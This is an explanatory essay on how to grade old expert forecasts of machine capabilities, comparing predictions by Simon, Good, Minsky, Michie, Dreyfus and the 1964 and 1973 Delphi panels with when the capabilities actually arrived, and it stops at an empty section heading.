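# Which machine capabilities have expert forecasts misjudged, and in which direction?

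## How can an old forecast about machines be graded?

Technology forecasting means predicting when a machine or technique will appear, what it will do and how fast it will spread. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces its modern form to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. People began making forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, almost as soon as the field existed. Since 1957, AI researchers, and later economists, survey panels and professional forecasters, have published predictions of when machines would play chess, translate, drive, fold laundry or prove theorems.

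Many of the forecast dates have passed, so anyone can now compare the forecasts with what happened. Plenty were wrong, and the errors may form a pattern. One hypothesis is that experts repeatedly expected physical skills too early, while they expected abstract reasoning too early in the founding years of AI and too late after 2016. Testing this requires clear grading rules, because two people can compare the same forecast with the same machine and disagree about the size of the error, or even its direction.

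### What a forecast has to contain

A grader needs a task, a date or a probability, and a standard for deciding when a machine has done the task. A milestone is a task of this kind whose first achievement has a date. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence behind current AI forecasts, Costa (2026) similarly asks for a measurable target and a rule for deciding when it has been reached.

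*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found many of them too vague to grade. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against measurements. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder to grade, because it is unclear whether a program that only passes IQ tests would count, or a chess program that beats the best human players. A grader who accepts chess can call the forecast correct, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, while one who requires general intelligence will say the forecast date was far too early.

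Famous sayings about thinking machines tend to have this defect, and they are also a biased sample. People repeat predictions that are striking, so the well-known ones tend to be the boldest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, argues that later writers commonly exaggerate the early hype. That hype came from a few prominent people, while others, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were much more cautious.

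Forecasts are also hard to grade when they give probabilities in words instead of numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but President Kennedy may well have read them as encouragement. Similarly, if a forecaster wrote that machines would "likely" translate by 1980, a grader can't tell exactly what probability the forecaster meant.

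*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Kott and Perconti, two US Army scientists, discarded sources without a firm date and phrases such as "growing role of information", which left 81 statements. They also cut qualifiers, so "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will exist" became "X will exist". This makes the statements feasible to mark, but it treats a hedged forecast as a confident one. Ten experts then marked the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a technology that did some of what the forecaster had described. The experts sometimes disagreed. On whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six of the eight experts whose marks appear in the paper gave full credit, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0.

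Some forecasts give no arrival date, so their error can't be measured in years. "Fusion power will not be a significant source of energy in 2000" can only be graded true or false. Open Philanthropy commissioned a grading study that treated every forecast as a first-arrival date, which produced odd results. The study scored a 1975 description of the antennas that would stand at certain ground stations in 1985 as 13 years off, because the antennas already stood there in 1972. Claims that machines will never do some job can turn out false, but their error can't be measured in years either.

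### How a Delphi survey produces a date

Many of the better-documented forecasts come from groups. When experts meet to discuss a forecast, the loudest or most senior may sway the others. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi survey to avoid this. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. This repeats until opinions settle or for a set number of rounds. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, suggests that organisers draw the panel's attention to answers far from the middle and the reasons behind them.

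In the best-known early example, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer had each expert spread probabilities over a series of time intervals. From these they worked out the year by which each expert gave the event a 50 percent chance, then took the median and quartiles of those years. For "reliable weather forecasts" the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the experts' 50 percent years fell before 1972 and a quarter fell after 1988.

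Over later rounds the gap between quartiles shrank, typically to about five eighths of its original size. Growing knowledge may explain some of this, but anonymous pressure to conform or a clearer question would produce the same narrowing. One item concerned a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. Before the last round Gordon and Helmer added a note that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer printed questions. The quartiles went from 1985 and 2025 to 1984 and 2000, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990. The panel had also been through another round of feedback, so the new wording may not explain the whole change. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would happen gradually.

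A median date marks even odds, so even a perfectly calibrated panel would see about half of its events arrive later than the median. Where experts also gave a year by which they were 90 percent confident, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent year. If such a panel names a median date ten years away and the event takes fifteen, the miss counts only slightly against the panel. The quartiles show how much the experts differ from one another, not how uncertain they are about the date, and if they all make the same mistake, the spread will be very narrow.

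### Measuring the error

In a hypothetical example, a panel in 2000 gives 2010 as its median date for a robot that can fold a basket of mixed laundry, and a robot first does so in 2020.

The signed error is the year the machine arrived minus the year the panel predicted. If the panel predicted 2010 and the machine arrived in 2020, the error is +10. A positive error means the predicted year was too early, and a negative error means it was too late.

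The horizon ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the date of the forecast. Here it is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. The predicted date was too early if the ratio is above 1 and too late if it is below 1.

The two measures can rank errors differently, as a comparison with two more invented forecasts shows.

| Forecast wait | Actual wait | Signed error | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
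| 10 years | 20 years | +10 | 2 |
| 2 years | 10 years | +8 | 5 |
| 20 years | 5 years | −15 | 0.25 |

The laundry forecast is worse than the two-year forecast by signed error but much better by ratio. Its panel was off by a factor of two, while the other forecaster thought a ten-year problem was nearly finished. The better measure depends on the purpose: someone deciding when to retrain a workforce needs the error in years, but the ratio is more useful for assessing how well experts judged the difficulty of a problem.

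Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used the second kind of rule. As Kott and Perconti describe it, a forecast succeeded if the event missed the named year by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year. The laundry panel's forecast would have succeeded if the robot had arrived between 2007 and 2013. The two-year forecast would have had a margin of about seven months either way.

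Errors measured in years are lopsided because a forecast can be too early by any number of years, but too late by at most the wait it predicted. Averaging the ratios of actual to predicted wait creates a similar problem. Ratios of 4 and 0.25 are proportionally equal errors in opposite directions, yet their average is about 2.1, which looks like a habit of forecasting too early. Medians, or a count of the errors in each direction, are safer.

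Suppose somebody grades the laundry forecast in 2018, when no robot has yet fulfilled it. This is an open case, meaning that the forecast date has passed without the event and only a minimum error is known. The signed error is at least +8 and the ratio at least 1.8. Leaving out open cases would remove the worst of the too-early forecasts from the record. Forecasts whose dates still lie ahead create the opposite bias. If somebody in 2016 named 2040 for a milestone, a grader in 2026 can establish an error only if the machine has already arrived, which makes the forecast too late. A grader who counts these early arrivals should also account for the forecasts with distant dates that remain unfulfilled.

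For forecasts with probabilities there is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose the laundry panel gave a 50 percent chance by 2010, 70 percent by 2015 and 90 percent by 2020. If the event happened after 2015 but by 2020, the squared gaps are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.01, and their average is 0.25. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50 percent each time would also score 0.25.

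*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a score for weather forecasters, who could do better under other scoring schemes by hedging than by giving their real opinion. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes rain is 70 percent likely has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 70 percent and 0.30 if she says 100 percent. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles these values.) The score has no sign, so it can't show whether forecasters were too early or too late. It also depends on how hard the questions were, so a low score on easy questions may reflect less skill than a middling score on hard ones. Few old forecasts include probabilities, though, and most give only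 years.

### Feasibility and deployment

Feasibility means that a machine can do a task at all, and deployment means that it does the task in ordinary use. Supermarket self-checkout became feasible when a till first scanned, totalled and took payment for a trolley of shopping with no cashier present. Deployment came years later, when most shops had such tills. Price, law, habit and shoplifting can all delay deployment, though they have little to do with what the machine can do.

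Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full credit if a working system had passed its tests, was on commercial sale, or was in experimental use. They did not require armies to have adopted the technology, because adoption depends partly on whether a war breaks out.

Comparing forecasts of feasibility with forecasts of deployment could create a false difference between kinds of skill. In Gordon and Helmer's automation list, the item about IQ tests is about the "availability" of a machine, while the item about robots for refuse collection and housework is about "widespread use". If the robot forecast proves less accurate, part of the reason may be that widespread use is a higher bar. A fair comparison uses the same standard for both forecasts.

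### Domains and clusters

A capability domain is a group of similar tasks. The relevant domains here are physical manipulation (handling real objects, such as folding laundry or assembling a kit), driving, language, games, mathematics and coding. The last four mostly belong to symbolic cognition, which is reasoning over words, numbers or formal symbols.

Some tasks fit more than one domain. Driving combines perception, judgement and control, because a car has to detect a cyclist, estimate what she will do next, and brake. It therefore gets its own domain, and an error about driving is weak evidence about any one of those three skills. Translating speech takes hearing as well as language. A robot that plays table tennis is playing a game, but the difficulty is physical, so the task belongs with manipulation. Forecasts of machines that outdo people at everything span all the domains, so their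 errors can't be traced to any one of them. Kott and Perconti had the same trouble with weapons that fitted no category, and settled for the best compromise they could find. A grader needs to assign each task by its wording before looking at the error. Moving a task to "physical" after seeing that it took longer than forecast assumes that physical tasks run late, which the grading is meant to test.

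Errors in a domain cluster if they share a direction across different forecasters and decades. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of technology in general were as likely to be too early as too late, which makes an even split the natural baseline. Against that baseline, a short run of errors in one direction is weak evidence of clustering. If each error is independently as likely to be early as late, four forecasts in one domain will all err in the same direction one time in eight, and among six such domains there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one will show such a run.

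Even a long run of forecasts may contain less evidence than it seems to. Costa found that 52 of 71 quantitative measurements in his record of AI progress came from a single programme at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and warned against treating them as 52 independent replications. Similarly, twenty answers from one panel in one year are closer to one observation than to twenty, because the panel members share a mood, a set of recent headlines and often a questionnaire. A single panel can still be used to compare domains. If its dates were too early for both theorems and laundry, the error belongs to the panel or its period. If they were too early for laundry and too late for theorems, that is some evidence of a difference between domains. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave dates for both, so their forecasts can be compared in this way.

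The hypothesis about abstract reasoning is harder to establish than the one about physical skill because it predicts that forecasters' errors changed direction. Pooling seventy years of forecasts could hide this change, since too-early and too-late errors could cancel out. Establishing it requires several independent forecasters on each side of the change, and tasks similar enough that differences between them don't explain the reversal.

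## What did the founders of AI expect between 1957 and 1973?

The earliest forecasters of AI were also the people building it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the event that gave the field its name. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on one or more of a list of problems that included language and abstraction. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because every task on the list proved much harder than the proposal implied. This is a little harsh, since the founders expected an advance on at least one problem, not a solution to all of them. Armstrong and his colleagues also explain that the founders' confidence looked reasonable because computers already did mathematics that only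 skilled people could do, and nobody had strong grounds for thinking that an English sentence would be harder for them.

### Simon's four predictions

Herbert Simon, a social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, went further and named a deadline. He spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, and published the talk with Allen Newell as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The two had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in symbolic logic. They also developed NSS, an early chess program, with Cliff Shaw, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

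Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. None of the four predictions had come true by 1967.

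| Prediction | When it came true | Signed error | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | +30 | 4 |
| Important new theorem | 1976, 1996 or the 2020s, depending on the machine's share of the work | +9, +29 or more than +50 | 1.9, 3.9 or more than 6 |
| Music of aesthetic value | Disputed; 1997 is a fair candidate | about +30 | about 4 |
| Psychological theories as programs | 1980s on a loose reading, never on a strict one | about +15 at best | about 2.5 at best |

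IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The title was not at stake, and the championship is open only to people, so Simon's exception for rules that bar computers arguably applied all along. It seems more sensible to ask when a computer could first beat the champion. That took 40 years instead of the 10 Simon forecast, a ratio of 4. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon noted the same factor himself, but it describes his forecast as a win over a grandmaster, an easier milestone that the program Deep Thought reached in tournament play in 1988. Seven years after Simon's deadline, IEEE Spectrum (1974) still listed the best chess programs as class B, roughly the level of a competent club player.

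Some of his contemporaries, young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s, believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect, according to a history of the field quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016). Deep Blue won by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

Whether Simon's theorem forecast came true depends on how much the machine has to contribute. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but they had designed the argument themselves. In 1996 a program by William McCune found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s. The program did the searching, though mathematicians could dispute how important the result was. If the theorem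 must be clearly important and the machine must do most of the work, the forecast was not met until the 2020s. Fortune (1958) was more cautious than Simon, calling it possible that a computer would "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. That was correct, but it could hardly have failed because it gave no date.

Simon had some early evidence for his prediction about music. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and he told his audience that a competent judge found the results interesting. His prediction set a higher standard, considerable aesthetic value, and critics take no formal vote on when music meets it. It may have come true in 1997, when listeners at a University of Oregon concert took a piece by David Cope's program EMI for genuine Bach. But the listeners weren't critics, and EMI recombined patterns from Bach's own music, so a sceptic can reasonably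 say the piece doesn't count.

The prediction about psychology depended on what psychologists would adopt, so in the terms used earlier it was a forecast of deployment, while the other three were mainly about feasibility. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* describes how slowly psychologists took up the idea of thought as computation. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer by the mid-1960s, but of the 83 hours it ran in an average week, 56 went on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thought. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists resisted. Attitudes changed only when personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, after which the idea spread widely. The prediction could be called fulfilled in the 1980s if any theory phrased in terms of information processing counts, but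 it never came true if "most theories in psychology" has to include those about personality or social groups.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. According to Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (1958), he thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. He particularly disliked Simon's claim that machines that "think", "learn" and "create" already existed, and wanted those words carefully defined. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what people mean when they apply the words to human beings.

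Simon never retracted the predictions, and in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is defensible if the aim was to name things that computers would eventually do, but the predicted timescale was too short by a factor of about two at best, and more often four. All four predictions came from one pair of authors in one talk, so they aren't independent. They all concern symbolic or artistic work, so they can't show whether Simon was better or worse at judging physical skills.

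### Any work that a man can do

Simon did forecast physical work in 1960, when he predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do." This is among the most quoted predictions in the history of AI. As of 2026 it has not come true, so its signed error is at least +46 years and its horizon ratio is at least 3.3.

Muehlhauser gives the sentence's context, which complicates it. Simon was using the economic idea of comparative advantage to discuss which jobs people would hold in 1980. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, machines might be able to do every job while people kept the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. Simon expected those to be jobs that needed "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively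 rough", such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. He also included some kinds of problem solving that have no set procedure, and face-to-face services.

Simon largely had the order right and only the dates wrong for manipulation. Machines now prove theorems and write software, while people still do most of the work on building sites and in untidy rooms. The rest of his list is less impressive. AI systems in the 2020s do a good deal of problem solving without a set procedure, and because Simon wrote only "some kinds", almost any outcome would fit his forecast.

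The order was also an economic ranking. Simon said that mach​ine reasoning and rough manual work by robots would both be technically possible by 1980, not that manual work would come later. His forecast for physical work therefore missed by more years than his forecast for reasoning. In 1960, his predictions were a useful guide to which jobs would resist automation, but a badly misleading one to when a robot could dig a trench unaided.

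### Good's moving date and Minsky's missing quotation

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, forecast the arrival of machine intelligence at least four times, and his date changed. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that before the century ended someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

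Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date by sixteen years. The revision was in the right direction, but his margins were much too narrow. His 1959 range allowed for an error of a factor of 1.5 either way. If the target is the ultraintelligent machine, which still did not exist in late 2026, his 1962 forecast was off by a factor of at least 4 and his 1970 forecast by at least 2.3. The "useful artificial brain" of 1959 is a lower bar. The language models of the 2020s arguably meet it, but they arrived more than thirty years after the end of his range.

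In 1962 Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary one. Like Simon, Good thought most of the difficulty lay in reproducing the abilities people share with animals. But he expected engineers to build lizard-level intelligence first and work upwards. Instead, they built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess without any of a lizard's abilities.

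Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was usually vaguer. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", the forecast was not strictly wrong. In 1967 he wrote more boldly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. A generous grader in 2026 might accept that the forecast has since come true, about thirty years late.

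Minsky may not have made his most famous forecast. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about the Stanford robot Shakey. It quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell jokes. Muehlhauser lists several reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky vehemently denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, one of the Shakey researchers, said that Darrach described the robot hurrying between offices although nobody had demonstrated it to him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

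Neither the quotation nor the article's report that other researchers asked for fifteen years belongs in a record of forecasts. Minsky's later account isn't reliable evidence either. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that line back only to 1981. What Minsky expected in 1970 remains unclear.

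### What the rest of the field thought

A few prominent optimists may not represent the field as a whole. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a modern phone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

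Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, conducted the first known survey in 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when there would be a computing system with adult human-level intelligence, and published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding).

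The first group's forecast had failed by 1992. The second group's window closed in 2022, when few people would have said that a machine had matched an adult in all abilities. The largest group was therefore the most accurate. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022. If the AI systems of 2026 have reached the adult level, that median was very accurate, with a horizon ratio of only about 1.1.

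That number is partly luck, because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years. Somebody who expected human-level machines in 2005 would have been grouped with somebody who expected them in 2020. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, either. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field expected thinking machines by 1980. AI Impacts found that all six public predictions in its collection from before 1980 put human-level machines less than 30 years away. Optimists may have been more inclined to publish. But most of the famous predictions also predate 1972, and by then researchers had seen several projects disappoint, so the survey respondents and the public forecasters may differ partly because they gave their views at different times.

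Fifteen years before Moravec's paradox appeared in print, Michie wrote that robotics looks like the simplest branch of AI but is really the most complex, because "every man is a Grandmaster" at finding his way around and putting things together by hand. People practise these skills all their lives without noticing, so they assume the skills are easy. He argued that sending a machine down to the tobacconist was much harder than the Apollo guidance computer's task of taking a spacecraft to the Moon and back, since the front door might be locked or the stairs blocked.

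### A panel dates its products

Michie's poll asked about intelligence in general. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) used a three-round Delphi survey to ask AI experts about particular products, which is far more useful for comparing domains. A popular account in IEEE Spectrum says that 41 experts took part and gives the expected date of a prototype for each of nine products. Six of these products are specific enough to grade, at least roughly.

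| Product | Domain | Expected prototype | Candidate for arrival | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot with eye–hand coordination | Physical manipulation | about 1980 | By 1974 in narrow form; long after 1980 in broad form | Negative or strongly positive |
| Game player that masters many games and learns new ones | Games | by 1980 | 2017 | about +37 |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | Language | mid-1980s | 2016 | about +31 |
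| Order taker that answers spoken questions | Language | about 1980 | late 1990s | about +17 |
| Tutor close to the level of a human teacher | Language | early 1980s | 2020s | about +40 |
| Identification by fingerprint, voice or face | Perception | late 1970s | early 1980s for fingerprints, 2010s for faces | A few years to over +30 |

The arrival dates are judgement calls. The game player's date is that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules, though it trained separately on each. The typewriter's date is the year Microsoft researchers reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Someone who accepts more transcription mistakes could choose 1997, when dictation software for continuous speech went on sale, which would cut the forecast error to about +12.

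The other three products are hard to grade. An "automated intelligence system" that draws insights from streams of data could mean many programs or none. The automatic diagnostician only had to accept data directly from patients, a standard so loose that almost any date could count as its arrival. Artificial organs belong more to medicine than to AI.

On these figures, the experts' dates for language and games were far too early, by horizon ratios of roughly 3 to 6. The factory robot is only weak evidence against the idea that forecasters go most wrong on physical skills, because its description was ambiguous. Firschein and colleagues described inspection and assembly in "a wide variety" of factories, which was nowhere near possible in 1980, but gave the date for prototypes "with eye–hand coordination skills", which already existed. The same article mentions a Hitachi machine that used a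 television camera to pick objects off a moving conveyor, and a General Motors laboratory system that used vision to fit wheels onto hubs. Because only one item concerned manipulation, and it was ambiguous, the panel's forecasts don't show whether experts misjudge physical skills more than symbolic ones. They do give good evidence that optimism about symbolic tasks extended beyond Simon and Minsky.

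The organisers noted a tendency to overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one. They also found that experts rated their own expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs. As a result, most people described themselves as moderately expert, and the best-informed answers carried too little weight.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the tasks out of reach

The best-known critic of these hopes was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI researchers to alchemists. Dreyfus argued that digital computers suited tasks that rules could fully describe, such as simple games and word-by-word lookup. He set no dates, but he thought computers could not translate ordinary language, recognise varied or distorted patterns, or solve open-ended problems, because these tasks depended on context and a sense of what mattered.

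Chess fell between the two groups. Its rules are exact, but the number of possible continuations grows very quickly, and Dreyfus held that strong players do not search through them. They first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, which he thought a program could not do. He pointed out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the NSS program in 1960. Opponents often accused him of saying that no computer would ever play good chess, but he maintained that he had only described the programs of the day. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. If he did mean that searching through continuations could never reach master level, Deep Blue proved him wrong thirty years later, since it played mostly by searching.

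He did better on language for a long time. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine translation of general scientific text existed or was in immediate prospect, and the US government cancelled its funding. Michie called the interpretation of language the "graveyard" of many well-financed projects. Programs built from hand-written rules never translated well. Neural networks, which run on digital computers but learn from examples, began to do so in the 2010s.

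Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's critique of 1960s methods was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that many in the field had misrepresented it. He also noticed that Dreyfus often wrote "impossible for a digital computer" when he meant impossible for one programmed with the methods of the time. Dreyfus was right about translation and pattern recognition in that narrower sense, but his literal claim was wrong, since machines now do both every day.

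Shannon made a similar but more cautious criticism in 1961. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had a simple job. This describes neural networks fairly well, although they turned out to be software running on fairly conventional chips. In 1963 he said he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and this forecast was also correct.

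Dreyfus went further in a 1967 essay and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, arguing that a machine would need something like a human body to be intelligent in the way people are. Programs without bodies now translate and hold conversations, and they arrived before any robot that could reliably run Michie's errand to the tobacconist.

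## What did the 1964 RAND Delphi panel get wrong, domain by domain?

In 1964, a year before it released Dreyfus's comparison of AI researchers to alchemists, RAND published Gordon and Helmer's Delphi survey, which was much more hopeful about what computers would do. The survey's panel predicted dates for 25 developments in automation, including the IQ-test machine and the robot refuse collectors mentioned earlier. Unlike Simon's four predictions of 1957, the list includes an item on driving and one on physical work, and a single panel dated all the items over a few months.

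### Who answered

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the respondents worked at RAND and another seven were RAND consultants. The outsiders included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Engineers (20) and physical scientists (17) were the largest professional groups. The breakdown has no category for computing, so the respondents were technically educated people, few of whom worked on AI.

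The 1964 RAND study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the automation panel proposed developments. In the second, its members estimated how likely each development was in successive periods. The last two rounds returned to items on which members still disagreed, and the final one included the reasons panelists had given for minority opinions.

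The automation panel was small, and its membership changed from round to round. Its members returned 10 questionnaires in the first round, 10 in the second, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. The participation rates in the appendix imply that 26 people took part at some point, 11 of them only once and just 4 in all four rounds. Some were volunteers from other panels. Each median therefore comes from at most 19 people, many of whom had not followed the earlier arguments. One respondent wrote that a single expert's opinion was worth more than several experts' opinions diluted by those of many guessers.

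Gordon and Helmer also chose which items to pursue at their own discretion. The second questionnaire listed a phonetic typewriter and personal pocket-size computers, but neither is among the final 25. The final list therefore can't show how well the panel would have judged pocket computers, one of the largest changes in computing.

### The dates and what happened

Gordon and Helmer gave only a few of the medians as numbers. They drew the rest as bars on a graph, in order of date, so an item's position limits what its median can be. For example, automated interpretation of medical symptoms comes after an item with a median of 1979 and before one at about 1988. In the table, "about" marks a reading from the graph, and a range gives the limits set by an item's position. The arrival dates are judgements about when a machine came into ordinary use. The ratios use 1964 as the starting year.

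| Development | Domain | Median forecast | Arrival | Signed error | Horizon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | Monitoring | 1974 | 1975 | +1 | 1.1 |
| Direct link from shops to banks | Record-keeping | 1974–1978 | mid-1980s | +7 to +11 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Libraries that find and copy documents automatically | Language | 1974–1978 | late 1990s | about +19 to +23 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
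| Automated look-up of legal information | Language | about 1978 | 1995 | +17 | 2.2 |
| Language translator (science panel) | Language | about 1972 | 2015 | +43 | 6.4 |
| Language translator with correct grammar (automation panel) | Language | about 1978 | 2015 | +37 | 3.6 |
| Automatic management decisions in industrial and national planning | Symbolic cognition | 1979 | Open | at least +47 | at least 4.1 |
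| Interpretation of medical symptoms | Symbolic cognition | 1979–1988 | about 2023 | +35 to +44 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| Robot services for refuse, housework and sewers | Physical manipulation | about 1988 | Open | at least +38 | at least 2.6 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Symbolic cognition | 1990 | about 2023 | +33 | 2.3 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | Driving | 1990–2010 | 2015 for autopilots only | +5 to +25 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

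Every date in the table was too early. The most accurate forecast, on air traffic, was partly a forecast of a government programme. The US aviation authority already planned to computerise its control centres, and by 1975 it had equipped all of those that handle cruising aircraft with computers that tracked flights by radar. Nobody had a comparable schedule for robots or translation. A strict grader could still call the air traffic forecast open, because some light aircraft may fly without the equipment that identifies them.

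The errors are large even allowing for the experts' stated uncertainty. Their 90 percent year was typically 1.8 times as far away as their 50 percent year, so a ratio above 1.8 means that the machine arrived after a typical expert's 90 percent year. If the experts were well calibrated, that should happen about one time in ten. It happened for at least seven of the ten developments in the table, though these errors aren't independent, since one slow decade for computing would have delayed several developments together.

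The IQ machine and the robots allow the most direct comparison between symbolic and physical work, because the panel expected the robots only about two years before the IQ machine. In 2023 a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult IQ test and scored it at 155. Gordon and Helmer's wording allowed diagrams as well as printed questions, and language models became good at diagrams slightly later, but moving the date by a year or two barely changes the ratio. The robots the panel described still have not arrived, and household robots in ordinary use in 2026 mostly clean floors or cut grass. The panel therefore got the order wrong, which is some evidence that it underestimated the difficulty of physical work more than that of symbolic work, although the robot item was more demanding.

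It is also unclear how firmly anyone expected household robots. Gordon and Helmer's sketch of the year 2000 includes "many menial robot services", but only their sketch of 2100 mentions household robots by name. The survey item combined housework with refuse collection and sewer inspection, so respondents had to give one date for all three, even if they expected robots to inspect sewers long before they did housework. At least some respondents took the prospect seriously enough to discuss a law protecting household and service jobs from automation, but the panel rated this law the least desirable of ten possible responses to unemployment.

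The driving item has the same problem. Cars that steered and adjusted their speed on motorways went on sale around 2015, but governments have not built the automated roads that the item also named. If a grader requires both, the ratio is at least 1.3, possibly as high as 2.4, and still rising.

### What the extra rounds added

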